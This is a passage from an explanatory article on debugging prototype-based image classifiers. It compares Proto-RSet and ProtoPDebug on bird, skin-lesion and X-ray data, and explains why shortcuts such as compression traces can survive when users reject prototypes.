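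The loss of 6.4 points without retraining is also surprising, since deleting prototypes of coloured patches should have little effect on photographs without patches. Perhaps participants removed some useful prototypes, or some of the rejected ones also encoded part of the bird. Or the affected species may have scored lower than other species because they had fewer prototypes left to add to their scores.

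For one participant who had found all 27 clear cases, the researchers counted the prototypes whose highlighted box still lay mostly on a patch. Proto-RSet's model had seven, all of which the participant had overlooked. ProtoPDebug's model had 21, because its penalty discourages matches but does not rule them out. These counts could miss prototypes that respond to a patch even though their box lies beside it, as happened on the stop signs.

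### A skin-lesion prototype that the model could not lose

The second test of Proto-RSet used HAM10000, a collection of skin-lesion photographs in seven categories. The ProtoPNet had 21 unique prototypes, and the researchers, who are not skin specialists, judged that ten either lay outside the lesion or duplicated another prototype. They removed nine, and test accuracy rose from 70.4 to 71.0 per cent. Proto-RSet could not remove the tenth without exceeding the loss limit. When the researchers removed it anyway, accuracy fell to 57.9 per cent.

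Donnelly and colleagues present this as a useful warning. It is useful to someone who wants to simplify a model, but more ambiguous to someone looking for shortcuts. One would expect a strong shortcut to appear as a prototype that seems irrelevant to the disease but that the model cannot do without. Proto-RSet judges a removal by the loss on the training images, where the shortcut works. If a yellow square marks every stop sign, removing the prototypes that respond to it may raise the training loss so much that the software blocks the removal. The researchers recognised this problem in the bird study, where they raised the limit from 1.1 to 1.2 times the lowest loss because the patches had made the training loss a less reliable guide.

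To remove the tenth prototype as well, they added 25 new prototypes from randomly chosen patches of the training images. Nine of the new prototypes showed mainly background. After they removed these nine and the original ten, the model with the remaining 27 prototypes was as accurate as the original.

So the model didn't need that particular prototype, but it may still have needed the information in it, since the new patches came from the same images and the same unchanged backbone. If the tenth prototype had encoded, say, the lighting of one clinic, a new patch showing a lesion from that clinic could encode it too. HAM10000's test images probably share such cues with the training images, and the case study includes no test on images from elsewhere.

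### What a user cannot reject

Removing every prototype that relies on a shortcut can still leave the shortcut encoded in the backbone, as with the stop signs. Proto-RSet doesn't change the backbone, and Bontempelli and colleagues froze the backbone's pretrained layers in their experiments.

If people can see the shortcut, they can keep rejecting prototypes until none shows it. A compression trace is much harder to reject because people can't see it. In the earlier toy example, the prototype (1, 1) encodes a head and a trace, but its picture shows only a head. A user of Proto-RSet would keep it. A user of ProtoPDebug might approve it, and the remembering loss would then pull the prototypes of that class towards both the head and the trace. This could have happened with the chest X-rays, where an approved patch of lung may also have contained traces of how the hospital processed the image.

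It would not help the user much to suspect the trace. If the user forbids the part with the vector (1, 1), the forgetting loss pushes the prototype away from that vector, but not specifically towards the head or the trace. The prototype could move to (1, 0), where it would encode only the head, or to (0, 1), where it would encode only the trace. Both are equally far from the forbidden part, so the forgetting loss is the same, and the outcome depends on the other loss terms. If the trace predicts the label in the training images, those terms may well be lower when the prototype encodes only the trace.

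Bontempelli and colleagues acknowledge that debugging may become difficult if people cannot understand what the model has learned. They suggest that projection already addresses this, but they switched projection off in their own experiments because it tended to move prototypes closer to the shortcuts. They also never showed participants regions smaller than 200 pixels (about 14 by 14) because these were hard to spot, although a shortcut can be smaller than that.

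Other methods use different kinds of human feedback. R3, from *Improving Prototypical Visual Explanations with Reward Reweighing, Reselection, and Retraining* (2023), learns a score from human preferences about the explanations and uses it to improve the prototypes. In *Personalized Interpretability* (2025), users who find a prototype inconsistent sort its patches into two groups, and the system splits the prototype in two. For *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), computer science graduate students marked spurious concepts in PIP-Net and in another kind of model. Sorting patches could help with a prototype that matches both suns and dogs, but it can't separate a head from a compression trace if all the patches look like heads.

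Adding new prototypes, as Donnelly and colleagues did for the skin lesions, would not solve this problem either. If every training photograph of a species carries the trace, every patch that could replace a rejected prototype carries it too.
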